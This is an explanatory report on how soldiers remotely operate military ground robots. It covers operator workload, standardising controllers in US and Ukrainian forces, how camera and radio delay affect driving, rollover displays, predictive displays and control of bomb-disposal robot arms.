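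Learning to run missions takes much longer than learning the controls. Ukrainian operators may need a few months of training, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), and not every brigade can spare soldiers for that long. An operator who is very good with a gamepad may still plan missions badly. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, told Euromaidan Press of crews that had sent supply robots along the same route for half a year, which makes an ambush easy.

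### The head-down problem

A soldier looking at a screen can't watch the surroundings. If an enemy appears, the soldier has to put down the controls, pick up a weapon and work out what is happening. Someone else therefore has to stand guard, so operating the robot occupies half of a four-person fire team.

An operator can look away from the screen for at most the robot's neglect time, the same quantity used in the fan-out formula. A soldier who is teleoperating has to stop the robot before looking up. The robot in the earlier example needs 30 seconds of interaction and then runs for 90, so its operator could in principle spend three quarters of the time looking around.

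Mobility Engineering's *Man-Wearable Control Units for Military Robotics* describes a US Army demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, during the Iraq War that compared two ways of controlling an armed robot. The operator of one robot, MAARS, used a suitcase controller and sat apart from the fire team. Teammates near the robot had to describe what they saw, which caused delays and misunderstandings, and the operator was alone and possibly in danger. A member of the fire team controlled the other robot, Gladiator, from a unit worn on a vest. This was faster and more accurate, and the operator could do other work between robot tasks. But the operator was closer to the fighting, had more to carry, and needed protection while using the controls.

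The article concludes that the worn unit's benefits far outweigh its risks, but it gives no measurements, and the two robots differed in more than their controllers. Rick Davis, who wrote it, worked for Quantum3D, which sold wearable computers.

*82nd Airborne tests new portable robot for individual Soldiers* (Baker, 2019) describes a later Army trial in which squads spent three weeks using the CRS-I to clear rooms, search tunnels and find bombs while a live opposing force tried to hinder them. The trial was a good chance to measure the problem, but Baker doesn't report how often the enemy surprised an operator or how many soldiers had to stand guard. Chen and Joyner's 2009 experiment with gunners who also ran a robot comes closer to measuring it.

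Designers have tried to move some of the work from the eyes to other senses. *Human-Robot Teaming*, a 2005 paper by Tierney, Protzman and Samples on an Army research programme, suggests speech recognition or gestures for soldiers on foot, who have little room for a display. Chen and colleagues also survey directional sound and vibrating vests. A vibration could warn a soldier who is looking elsewhere that the robot is about to tip over. But soldiers still have to watch the picture to steer by camera, and speaking commands aloud near the enemy is a bad idea.

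Putting the operator in a vehicle provides some protection but requires more people. In 2024, one US unit testing early Robotic Combat Vehicles decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, instead of the two that planners had expected, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024).

Ukrainian crews have gone furthest in separating the operator from the robot. Hornet, dozens of kilometres from the Tarhan, is in far less immediate danger while staring at a screen than a soldier beside the robot would be, but can't look up and see what the camera has missed.

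### Why every robot had its own controller

Most early military robots used their makers' own protocols for exchanging messages with a controller, so each robot needed a custom control unit, as Mobility Engineering's *Multi-Robot Operator Control Unit for Unmanned Systems* (2008) explains.

The way the US military bought robots made this worse. It sent well over 10,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan and bought about 80 percent of them through a process for urgent needs, according to *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy*. That was a reasonable way to get robots to soldiers facing roadside bombs, but it left little time to insist on a shared controller.

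Soldiers then had to learn a new interface for each machine. Tierney and colleagues wanted a consistent look and feel on every size of screen, so that a soldier who had learned one unit could use another. The National Research Council's workshop summary also called for control units that non-expert soldiers could exchange with little practice, that could handle several systems, and that fitted in with the soldier's other work.

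One controller can run two makers' robots only if the robots use the same messages, so a common look isn't enough. The US Army publishes a standard, the Interoperability Profile (IOP), for connecting robots, controllers and attachments. For the robot that became the Centaur, the Army also required Multi-Operator Control Unit (MOCU) software, which a Navy research centre had developed (McVeigh, 2016, *Army Robotics Portfolio Update*). A company could still build the robot, but the government would control the software soldiers used to operate it.

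Other companies make the controllers themselves. QinetiQ's *Universal Controller* describes a controller with one or two screens, designed to run the Centaur and a heavier ground robot, as well as two small aircraft, the Puma and the Raven. Such a controller saves weight, spare parts and training when a military unit changes robots, but it doesn't make a soldier better at running several at once.

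### Ukraine's "zoo"

Ukrainian units have a much larger version of the same problem, which soldiers call the "zoo". Ukraine has about 270 makers of ground robots and 550 models, according to Ihor Shmyryov of Brave1. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, one of the makers, told The Strategist that only 20 to 25 companies produce on a large scale. Soldiers say the number of models in use is closer to 200. Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, says the models differ even in their nuts, bolts, motors and power connectors.

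The 93rd Brigade has built what it calls a universal control board and fits it to all its robots, so that at least the electronics are the same. It also adds its own cameras and Starlink terminals. Starlink is the usual way to control robots at long range, but the robots don't come with it. The brigade limits itself to at most ten trusted models and uses two of them for most of its work. These modifications require skilled technicians, whom units only now getting their first robots may not have.

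Droid Box is a commercial control system that DevDroid launched in October 2025 for other makers to build into their robots. The company says it can save them up to six months of development. Ukraine's defence ministry has since approved it for military use. DevDroid says the system is on more than 1,000 robots across eight models. Seven of the eight models that Militarnyi lists carry a machine gun or grenade launcher, whereas most Ukrainian robots carry supplies. DevDroid's total is also small compared with the more than 22,000 robots that the ministry has contracted for 2026.

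In August 2026, the ministry's procurement agency announced its first tender for ground robots that meet ministry specifications. The robots must provide reliable remote control and send the operator video and data on how the system is working, according to LB.ua's *Defence Procurement Agency Launches First Tender for Ground Robotic Systems* (2026). The published summary doesn't mention a common controller. No manufacturer can win more than half of the order in any class, so units will keep getting robots from several makers. Having several suppliers protects supply if a missile hits a factory, but it makes shared standards more important.

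### The case against a common controller

Central control of software can slow improvements. Under the Army's 2016 plan, a company that wanted to change MOCU had to submit a request to the Navy centre. McVeigh warned that the standard process for setting requirements and buying equipment took three to seven years, long enough for a robot to become obsolete before soldiers received it. Ukrainian soldiers told Euromaidan Press that their best practices go out of date in about six months. NUMO Robotics, which makes one of the Droid Box models, says it can add fixes from the front to new versions within days.

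A controller that has to suit every robot may suit some of them badly. One system that the US Army chose to evaluate in 2016 had two arms with five axes of movement each, a torso that could pitch, and two hands with one axis each. That makes 13 axes, but the two sticks on a gamepad control only four at a time. Special controls for the arms could be worth a few extra days of training. Even QinetiQ sells three controllers, according to its *Robot Controllers*, including a wearable one and another for large, fast vehicles on which a mistake could be dangerous.

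The National Research Council's workshop warned that if every robot has the same interface, an operator may not form a separate mental picture of how each one behaves. Someone used to the 32-pound CRS-I might expect a much heavier machine to stop just as quickly. Robots that use the same controller are also exposed to the same faults, so one bad update could disable a whole fleet.

These objections apply mostly to standardising everything, which armies don't have to do. A sensible compromise is to standardise the messages, the stop control, the mode display and the main warnings, and let makers design their own controls for specialised work. Soldiers would then find the most urgent controls and warnings in the same place on every unit, and a bomb-disposal team could still have a controller designed for the robot's arm.

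### Checks before a mission

Goodrich and Olsen proposed seven principles for robot interfaces in 2003, which Chen and colleagues summarise. Two of them are meant to free the operator from thinking about how the robot works. This is hard to reconcile with the workshop's warning about mental pictures. These two principles make more sense for a robot that avoids obstacles by itself than for one the operator steers, because steering requires knowing how wide the machine is and when it will tip over.

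Goodrich and Olsen's principles also do not cover stopping the robot, losing the link to it or protecting the operator. The first seven checks below apply those principles in order, and the last three cover the missing topics.

1. Switch from self-driving to teleoperation and back. It should take little time or effort, and the soldier should know at once how to act in the new mode.
2. Give the robot a short route in the most natural way the unit allows. Sketching it on a map is better than typing coordinates.
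3. If the soldier can send the robot somewhere by touching that place in the picture, try it with wet gloves on.
4. Look at how the unit uses its screen. The ground around the robot should get more space than menus and settings.
5. Try to change a value where it appears. If the screen shows the robot's speed, the soldier should be able to adjust it there.
6. Drive past a landmark, then find it again on the map or in a stored picture. The soldier shouldn't have to remember where it was.
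7. Trigger a low-battery warning. The soldier should notice it quickly, and it shouldn't cover the road.
8. Press stop in every mode, and measure how far the robot rolls.
9. Have a teammate cut the link without warning, and time how long the operator takes to notice that the picture has frozen.
10. Agree on who will guard the operator, and on a word that means "look up now".

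## Driving by camera and radio

Hornet steers by a camera picture that is narrow, flat and slightly delayed, and the steering commands take more time to reach the robot. People can drive this way, especially at the Tarhan's eight kilometres an hour, but they miss some hazards that a driver on board would notice, and they react late to others.

### What the camera leaves out

The most obvious loss when driving by camera is a wide field of view. A camera shows a slice of the scene ahead and nothing beside the vehicle, which researchers call the keyhole effect. In the 1980s, the US government's Sandia National Laboratories built a fleet of remotely driven vehicles, starting with a single 40-degree camera on a Jeep Cherokee. McGovern reports in *Experiences in Teleoperation of Land Vehicles* that the operator was uncomfortable turning corners even on ordinary roads and in car parks. Two more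 cameras widened the view to 120 degrees and made driving much easier. A single camera that turned with the steering wheel also worked, and worked better when the operator could turn it further by hand.

Drivers judge a bend by looking at a point on its inside edge, which they need to find one or two seconds before they start to turn. A narrow camera view can leave that point out, which makes corners hard. In their 2006 review, Chen and colleagues report that drivers with a restricted view often act too early and have more trouble judging their speed and the time left before a collision.

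A wider view has its own drawbacks. Fitting more of the scene onto the same screen leaves fewer pixels for each object and makes the robot seem to go faster, so drivers usually slow down. The distortion can also make them feel sick.

Operators also find it hard to judge distance. A single camera flattens depth, especially on ground robots, whose cameras sit low. The ground between 5 and 10 metres ahead fills about 3 degrees of the view from a camera half a metre up, compared with about 8 degrees from a driver's eye height of 1.5 metres. Sandia's screens also showed the scene at 0.4 to 0.7 of its natural size, and most operators felt further from obstacles than they were. McGovern cites research suggesting that the picture should be about 25 percent larger than life for accurate judgement, but enlarging it on a given screen means showing less of the scene.

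Two cameras side by side can restore some depth perception. Chen and colleagues review a 1998 experiment by Scribner and Gombash in which the number of obstacles that drivers hit differed significantly between single and stereo pictures. Stereo helped with ditches and unfamiliar ground, but it also increased stress and motion sickness.

Ditches, holes and drop-offs are probably the hardest hazards to spot on a screen. Sandia's operators usually couldn't tell a small ditch from a change in the colour of the ground until the vehicle hit it and the horizon jumped. Colour screens helped with other hazards. Orange traffic cones disappeared on black-and-white screens, so the engineers had to cover them with white paper.

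A remote driver also can't feel the vehicle move. In a simulator experiment that McGovern cites, drivers took an average of 0.56 seconds to respond to a sudden gust of wind when the simulator stood still, and 0.44 seconds when it moved with the simulated car. Any radio delay would add to that difference of about an eighth of a second. Feeling a different vehicle's movement can also cause steering errors. When the US Army had soldiers drive robots from inside a moving command vehicle, they tended to oversteer whenever their own vehicle turned one way and the robot had to turn the other.

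### Slopes that look level

McGovern lists the accidents in Sandia's fleet. Five happened while the operator was watching the vehicle directly, and in four of those the operator misjudged a distance and hit a fence, a tree or a post. All nine accidents while driving by camera were rollovers.

The nine accidents involved the same small Suzuki all-terrain vehicle, mostly near its top speed of 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour on a motocross track with slopes of up to 45 degrees. Larger or slower robots may well have other kinds of accident more often. But the operators expressed surprise as the vehicle went over. Their control station didn't measure or display the vehicle's tilt, and their accounts afterwards suggest they had no sign it was in danger.

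On an even side slope, a fixed camera tilts by the same amount as the ground, so the ground runs straight across the screen and can look level. The operator needs a horizon, a wall or a tree to see the vehicle's lean. Level ground can also look sloped from a tilted robot, as Corujeira, Silva and Ventura (2018) explain in *Attitude Perception of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle*. They also describe a robot that rolled over in the ruins of the World Trade Center while its camera gave no indication of it. Lewis and Wang (2007), in *Gravity-Referenced Attitude Display for Mobile Robots*, mention other operators who failed to realise that their robot had rolled.

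Simple geometry gives the steepest side slope on which a robot can stand:

tan(tipping angle) = half the track width / height of the centre of gravity

Suppose a supply robot's tracks are 80 centimetres apart and its centre of gravity is 50 centimetres above the ground. It tips over sideways on a slope of about 39 degrees. If soldiers stack ammunition and water on top and raise the centre of gravity to 70 centimetres, it tips at about 30 degrees. Bumps and fast turns lower the limit further. The camera picture looks the same with or without the load, so an operator who learned the robot's limits when it was empty can easily roll it when it is loaded.

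Showing the robot's tilt helps, but how much depends on the display. UMass Lowell's *Situation Awareness for Variable Geometry Robots* describes Drury and colleagues' test of a display for a small tracked robot that can lie flat or rear upright. The display showed the robot's current shape and its forward or backward lean. Corujeira and colleagues report that 5 of 19 participants tipped the robot with the display and 11 tipped it without.

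Lewis and Wang tried a gravity-referenced view, in which the camera picture stays level with the real horizon and the robot's body appears to lean. In a 2004 experiment, operators using it were more aware of the tilt, chose flatter and more direct routes, and finished sooner. But when Lewis and Wang compared it with a fixed camera plus a separate tilt indicator, the two groups rolled their robots over at about the same rate. The gravity-referenced view showed sideways lean but not forward or backward lean, and it could hide sudden dips. The operators with the separate indicator mostly judged the slope from the landscape anyway, as an indicator is easy to ignore when reading it means looking away from the road.

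Some researchers have therefore turned to touch. Corujeira and colleagues built a handle that twists the operator's forearm and bends the wrist to match the robot's tilt. They tested it on 22 people who judged angles without driving, so its effect on rollovers is unknown. *Teleoperated Ground Vehicle Rollover Prevention via Haptic Feedback* (2022) describes a device that squeezes the operator's fingers, and a calculation that uses the vehicle's geometry and sensor readings to predict when a wheel will lift. A warning like this could be more useful than the angle alone, because the operator may not know how far the robot can safely tilt with its current load, but the calculation would have to take that load into account. A tilt sensor also measures only the slope under the robot, so an operator who can't see how steep a bank is still has to approach it slowly.

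### Frames, pixels and bandwidth

Video takes up most of what a robot's link can carry. Without compression, the amount is easy to work out:

bandwidth = frames per second × pixels per frame × bits per pixel

A black-and-white picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits for the brightness of each, takes about 2.5 million bits, so ten pictures a second need about 25 million bits a second. If the link can carry only half of that, the crew has to accept five frames a second, half as many pixels, or 16 shades of grey instead of 256. Modern compression greatly reduces the total, partly by sending only what has changed since the last frame, but the crew still faces the same choice on a weak link. Compression also adds to the delay.

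Older studies suggest that drivers need video of at least 8 to 10 frames a second. In a 2003 study described by Chen and colleagues, French and colleagues had operators drive a ground robot with video at 2, 4, 8 and 16 frames a second. At the two lowest rates, operators took longer to complete the course and reported a higher workload. Navigation errors, target identification and situation awareness did not differ significantly, perhaps because operators slowed down to stay accurate. French's group recommended at least 8 frames a second. McGovern had found in 1991 that driving was no worse at 7.5 frames a second than at 30. A review by Van Erp and Padmos put the minimum at 10, because people may judge speed and motion less well below that.

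These studies are more than twenty years old, but the limit probably depends more on human vision than on the equipment, so it should still be a reasonable guide. It can't be the same at every speed, though. At 8 frames a second, a robot going 10 kilometres an hour moves 35 centimetres between frames, and one going 30 kilometres an hour moves about a metre. A low frame rate also adds delay, because each picture gets older until the next one replaces it. This added delay reaches 125 milliseconds at 8 frames a second and half a second at 2 frames a second.

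When the link weakens, the crew should choose whether to reduce resolution or frame rate based on the terrain. McGovern reports that Sandia's operators could follow a well-marked road with extremely poor resolution as long as nothing was in the way, but off the road they needed detail to recognise obstacles and choose a path. On a firm track, it therefore makes sense to reduce resolution first and keep the picture moving smoothly. Among craters, the operator would do better to slow down and accept a lower frame rate to keep the resolution.

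### Two delays and the distance they cost

Video delay is the time between something happening in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen. Command delay is the time between the operator moving the controls and the robot responding. An operator looking at a crater sees it from where the robot was one video delay ago. After the operator starts to turn, the robot continues on its old course for one command delay. Before a correction based on the current picture can take effect, the robot therefore travels:

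distance = speed × (video delay + command delay)

During a total delay of 300 milliseconds, the robot travels 0.8 metres at 10 kilometres an hour and 2.5 metres at 30. It travels further while the operator reacts and while it brakes. The table uses assumed values of one second for reaction time and 3 metres per second squared for braking, which is fairly gentle but plausible on loose ground. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate.

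| Speed | Distance during 300 ms of delay | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km/h | 0.8 m | 2.8 m | 1.3 m | 4.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.7 m | 5.6 m | 5.1 m | 12.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 8.3 m | 11.6 m | 22.4 m |

The delay makes up only about a ninth of the total at 30 kilometres an hour. Driving slower helps an operator stop in time much more than a faster link does.

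Delay does more harm to steering, because a driver steers by making small corrections and watching the effect of each one. McGovern describes how novices at Sandia turned the wheel a little, saw nothing happen, and turned it further. By the time they saw the vehicle respond, it was turning too much, and they made the same mistake in the other direction. The vehicle weaved down the course, which operators found very stressful. Oversteering also contributed to several of the rollovers, for example by sending the vehicle over the edge of a bank. After some minutes of practice, drivers made slower and smaller movements and the weaving decreased.

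Both delays vary a lot between systems. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured them on a real car that they drove remotely in Luxembourg over a commercial 5G network. The video delay averaged 202 milliseconds, with an uncertainty of about 50 because the measurement method was crude, and sometimes exceeded 300. A command and its reply together took 47 milliseconds, so the command alone probably took about half that. Since a round trip over the network took only 28 milliseconds, most of the video delay must have come from capturing, compressing, decoding and displaying the picture, and a faster network would barely have reduced it. The car's steering also sometimes followed a command as much as 750 milliseconds late. Testouri's group considered the car safe to drive remotely below 20 kilometres an hour, but based this on the measured delays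 rather than a safety trial.

Other links are much slower. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues put the usual round-trip delay for remotely driven vehicles at 0.1 seconds to more than a second. One satellite link between Washington and California took about 0.75 seconds.

### How much delay a driver can handle

Experiments disagree about when delay starts to matter. In 1988, Frank, Casali and Wierwille asked people in a driving simulator to stay in their lane at 55 miles (89 kilometres) an hour. Their control of the vehicle was significantly worse with a delay of 170 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed travels 4.2 metres.

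In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people, with an average age of 23, drive a simulated robot along a route by joystick, with commands delayed by 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The first significant drop in speed and accuracy between consecutive delays came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes picked up changes linked to mental workload at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that people were already working harder to drive equally well.

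These changes in brain activity levelled off at a delay of about 400 milliseconds, which the researchers suggest as the maximum allowable. That seems too long for a crew whose robot has to stay on a narrow track, since accuracy had already fallen at 300 milliseconds.

The third experiment had no human driver. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, had an automatic controller steer a simulated car from delayed camera pictures at a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour. They made 180 runs, 30 under each of six conditions. The table gives the delays they added and the approximate totals, which include the delays their system already had:

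| Added video delay | Added command delay | Total delay | Runs completed, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 71 ms | 30 |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 28 |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 15 |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 296 ms | 11 |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 294 ms | 9 |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 3 |

Performance fell most steeply between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added video delay, or about 145 and 220 in total. Half of the runs had already failed at 150 milliseconds of added delay. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse later, between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added delay.

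The fourth and fifth rows support the distance formula, which depends only on the sum of the video and command delays. The two conditions split the delay differently, but their total delays and numbers of completed runs are nearly the same. The third and fifth rows show that adding command delay to a fixed video delay made performance worse, apparently because the total delay grew.

The thresholds differ partly because the driving speeds did. The studies also counted delay differently. Khalil and Kwon's 150 milliseconds came on top of a delay of about 70, while the figures from the ten-person experiment include only the delay the researchers added to the commands. The tests for failure differed too, and failing to finish the route is a much worse outcome than a statistically detectable change in average speed. With only ten people, a small decline at delays below 200 milliseconds could easily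 have gone undetected.

The biggest difference is probably the driver. People who notice a delay can slow down, make smaller corrections and look further ahead, and the ten participants did slow down. Khalil and Kwon's controller steered by old pictures as if they were current. Its failure shows what happens when a driver doesn't adapt to the delay. That is a concern for software that steers over a remote link, but it doesn't establish how much delay a soldier can handle.

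There is therefore no single safe delay for a ground robot. A crew can get a more useful figure by driving its own robot round a marked course at its usual speed, adding delay in steps, and noting the delay at which the robot starts to weave.

A changing delay may be harder to handle than a steady one, because the driver can't learn how far ahead to steer. Chen and colleagues report that operators often oversteer and repeat commands when the delay is unpredictable. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between steady and varying delays, but their varying delay changed by less than 10 percent of the average. Earlier experiments with much larger variations had mixed results. The delay could easily change more than it did in Zheng's study if a robot switches from a mobile-phone network to a satellite link halfway round a bend.

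### Move and wait

When the delay exceeds about one second, operators usually stop trying to steer continuously. They drive the robot a short way, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and then move again. In one of the earliest experiments on long delays, in 1963, Sheridan and Ferrell found that the time to complete a movement with a remote arm grew by much more than the delay itself. With both the arm and a vehicle, the extra time comes from waiting out the delay again at every stop.

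Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, the total delay is 1.5 seconds, and the operator needs a second to study each new picture. A move of 2 metres takes 2 seconds, followed by 2.5 seconds of waiting and looking. Covering 100 metres this way takes 225 seconds, compared with 100 seconds without stopping. With moves of 5 metres, it takes 150 seconds, but the operator has to be sure from a single picture that the next 5 metres are safe, which is difficult when ditches don't show up in the picture.

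Moving and waiting is safer than weaving, because the robot is standing still when the operator decides what to do next. In Ukraine it also leaves the robot standing in the open for more than half the trip in the first of these examples, where a drone can find it. On a muddy slope, the robot may not get going again after it stops. (If the picture stops coming altogether, waiting for it is no longer a way of driving, and the crew needs another plan.)

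Sheridan recommended two ways around the problem. One was to give the robot instructions it could carry out by itself, as in supervisory control. The other was to show operators the likely effect of their commands before the real picture arrived.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator an estimate of where the robot is now. If a vehicle is turning at 10 degrees a second and the video is 0.6 seconds late, the vehicle has turned 6 degrees further than the picture shows. A computer can estimate this extra turn from the operator's recent commands and the latest data from the vehicle. It can then draw a shadow vehicle on the delayed picture or shift the picture to the predicted viewpoint.

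The system in Brudnak's *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation* uses a computer model of the vehicle to make the estimate, so the operator gets immediate feedback. Experiments showed a significant improvement over driving with the uncorrected delay. However, shifting the picture exposes areas that the camera hasn't seen yet. In a follow-up, Brudnak (2020) added software to fill these holes and steady the image. He also designed two experiments, with twelve people each, to compare the display with driving under no delay and under uncorrected delay.

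A full vehicle model is hard to build and may be wrong for a robot carrying a new load. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested a predictor that needs no model of the vehicle. It updates its estimate like this:

rate of change of the estimate = rate of change of the delayed signal + λ × (delayed signal − estimate at that earlier time)

The first term assumes that the signal is still changing as it was when it left the vehicle. The second corrects for the estimate's error one delay earlier. The number λ sets the strength of this correction. If λ is too small, errors last a long time, and if it is too large, the estimate overshoots. For a steady delay of 0.3 seconds, the estimate becomes unstable when λ is above about 5.2 per second. A second version of the predictor blended this estimate of the vehicle's heading with one from a simple model of its steering.

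In the experiment, published in 2020, 19 people drove a simulated Humvee, a US military truck, round a track 810 metres long and 10 metres wide. They were to go as fast as possible while staying close to the centreline. The commands took about 0.3 seconds to reach the truck and the video took about 0.6 seconds to come back. Every driver completed 21 valid runs under seven conditions. Averaging the results for drivers of both skill levels gives these figures for steady delays:

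| | No delay | 0.9 s delay | 0.9 s delay with the blended predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to complete the track | 60.1 s | 63.4 s | 61.8 s |
| Average distance from the centreline | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 1.2 m |
| Average steering-wheel angle | 37° | 45° | 39° |

(Each distance is the reported area between the truck's path and the centreline, divided by the length of the track.) The blended predictor removed roughly half of the time that the delay had added, more than half of the loss in accuracy, and most of the extra steering. The version without the steering model helped less, and drivers still did worse with either version than they did without a delay.

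Even without prediction, these drivers averaged about 46 kilometres an hour with a delay three times as long as the one that stopped most of Khalil and Kwon's runs. They had up to an hour of practice, a wide track with a painted centreline, and signs giving a safe speed for each bend, so they could plan their steering in advance. The experiment also left out some of the worst driving, because Zheng's group did not count runs in which the truck left the track for more than five seconds or lifted two wheels, and excluded two people who were still struggling after the practice. A soldier on an unfamiliar track at night would probably not do as well.

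The simulator also made prediction easier than it would be in the field. It could produce a perfect picture from the truck's predicted position, but a real camera can't capture the view from a place it hasn't reached. A predictive display can show drivers the effect of their own steering early, which helps them stop weaving, but it can't show them new hazards any sooner, such as a soldier who stepped onto the track half a second ago.

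Another approach is to run the prediction on the vehicle, where the sensor data are fresh. The system in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) predicts the driver's intended path from delayed commands and a laser scan of the surroundings, then guides the vehicle along it. When people drove a simulated vehicle, the system significantly improved completion time, accuracy and steering effort at delays above 200 milliseconds. If the prediction is wrong, the vehicle will follow a route the driver didn't choose.

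*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) describes a vehicle with a smaller job. Its controller learns to correct for forces that the remote driver can't feel, such as the pull of a side slope. In a simulated lane change at 60 kilometres an hour, the largest deviation was 19 centimetres with a normal delay of about 60 milliseconds and 39 centimetres with a delay of 500 milliseconds. The error roughly doubled, but Ding and Eskandarian consider this acceptable, and on a road it probably is. The driver in the simulation was a simple control program, so the results don't show how well a person would work with the system.

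### Agreeing on which ground is passable

A vehicle that helps with the steering may assess the ground differently from its operator. It may detect firm soil under tall grass that looks impassable on the screen, or measure a dangerous side slope that looks level. In *Tele-Traversability*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey ways of judging whether a robot can cross terrain. They argue that for remotely driven robots, it also matters whether the robot's assessment matches the operator's.

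They propose several measures of agreement. One compares the points at which the operator and the robot would refuse to go on:

alignment = 1 − (difference between the two thresholds / range of possible thresholds)

If an operator accepts side slopes up to 20 degrees and the robot accepts them up to 30, their limits differ by 10 degrees. When the range under consideration is 40 degrees, their alignment is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The lowest possible score is zero. With a low score, a crew could expect conflicts in which the operator would override warnings or the robot would refuse routes that the operator wants.

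A route isn't safe just because the operator and the robot agree about it. Sandia's operators and a robot with no tilt sensor would both have judged the slope level. Feng and colleagues therefore also propose measuring collisions, workload and how often the operator has to step in. Their measures are preliminary, but they suggest a better terrain aid than a map coloured green and red. When the robot's assessment differs from what the operator can see, the control unit could show the reason, such as "side slope 28 degrees, limit with this load 30". The operator could then slow down or take another route before the robot started to lean.

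## Handling objects at a distance

Bomb disposal is the clearest example of a robot serving as a soldier's arm. The technician stays at a safe distance and uses the robot to inspect, grip and move a suspicious object. This involves the same problems as driving by camera, but with less room for error. A supply robot can often pass a post 10 centimetres closer than intended without trouble, but a gripper that reaches 10 centimetres too far hits the object.

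Armed forces are still buying robots for this work. The US Navy and Marine Corps have ordered 34 T7s, large L3Harris robots whose arms can lift nearly 300 pounds (136 kilograms), according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*. Singsit (2026) reports in *L3Harris delivers T4 and T7 ‘life-saving’ robotic systems to ADF* that the company has also supplied Australia with T7s and another model, the T4.

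### From approach to withdrawal

In general terms, the work has six steps:

| Step | What the operator has to judge | How a misjudgement shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | Whether the robot fits through the gaps and can cross the ground | A track drops into a hollow, or the body scrapes a wall |
| Inspect | What the object is, how big it is and what it touches | It looks different from a second angle |
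| Position the body | Whether the arm will reach, with room to move | The arm is fully stretched and still short |
| Move the arm | How far the gripper is from the object and everything near it | The gripper stops short, or the object shifts |
| Grip | Whether the jaws are on both sides, and how hard to squeeze | The jaws close on air, or the object slips or buckles |
| Withdraw | Whether the object is free, and whether the robot can carry it | Something else moves with it, or the robot starts to tip |

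Operators can see several of these mistakes only after the robot has touched something. This is the main difference from driving, where an operator who sees the robot getting too close to a post can usually still stop.

Handling an object can depend on how accurately the operator positions the robot's body. The TALON is a 115-pound (52-kilogram) robot that bomb-disposal teams have used widely. The version that the US Army tested in 2008 had an arm with only three joints. The arm couldn't swing sideways, so the operator had to aim it by turning the whole robot. With the gripper a metre from the centre of the turn, an error of one degree moves it 1.7 centimetres to the side, and it is hard to turn a tracked robot that precisely on gravel.

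### Moving the joints or moving the gripper

The simplest way to control an arm is to command each joint separately. This is easy to build but hard to use, because even moving the gripper in a straight line requires several joints to turn together.

On a robot arm with two 50-centimetre sections, the gripper might be 60 centimetres in front of the shoulder, at the same height. To move the gripper 10 centimetres straight forward, the operator has to lower the shoulder joint by 7.6 degrees and open the elbow by 15.1 degrees. If the operator moves the shoulder first, the gripper drops by 8 centimetres before the elbow brings it back up. That could be enough to hit a suspicious bag just below the gripper.

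The alternative is to command the gripper's position. The operator pushes the stick forward, and a computer works out how far each joint has to turn. This needs accurate joint sensors, because the computer can't place the gripper correctly if it has the wrong angles. This method also becomes difficult near full stretch. In the same example, moving the gripper from 99 to 100 centimetres takes 8 degrees at the shoulder and 16 at the elbow, so the joints have to turn very fast or the gripper has to slow down.

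Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation*, compared the two methods for the US Army. Twelve civilians aged 18 to 25 used a modified TALON to touch 20 targets, one after another, on an upright board that they could see only through the robot's cameras. They also tried a third method, in which they selected a point in the picture and the arm moved to roughly that place. The table shows how the two aided methods compared with joint-by-joint control:

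| | Steering the gripper | Selecting a point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental contacts | 80% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Time per target | 35% shorter | 35% longer |
| Reported workload | 25% lower | 16% lower |

Selecting a point was the slowest method. The arm stopped near the target, and the participant then had to switch back to joint control to finish. Automating the easy part of a movement saves little time if the operator still has to control the last few centimetres manually.

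The test probably overstates the benefit of gripper control a little, because the engineers who wrote the software also judged when participants had trained enough. Touching a board is also easier than picking something up. Still, an 80 percent drop in accidental contacts is large, and the Army's engineers had changed only the electronics and software of an ordinary TALON, keeping its motors and chassis.

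Some controllers also store preset arm poses, such as folded for driving or raised for looking around, so the operator can press one button instead of commanding a long series of joint movements. But the operator doesn't choose the path between poses, so the elbow may hit something outside the camera's view. Presets are therefore most useful before the robot reaches the object and after it has backed away.

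### Judging depth on a flat screen

A single camera makes depth hard to judge for a technician, as it does for a driver. The picture shows clearly whether the gripper is too high or too far left, but not how far it is from the object. People have similar trouble in virtual scenes. In *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, Ware and Balakrishnan (1994) found that participants made more errors when reaching into or out of the screen than when moving across it.

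Technicians have found ways to judge the distance between the gripper and an object, which the front view hides. One is to watch the gripper's shadow, which meets the gripper at the moment of contact. Another is to touch the object and see where the gripper stops, but Tyczka, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation*, warn that this could set off a bomb. A second camera at the side is safer because it shows the distance as a visible gap. The technician then has to combine the two views mentally and, when switching between them on one screen, remember what the hidden view showed.

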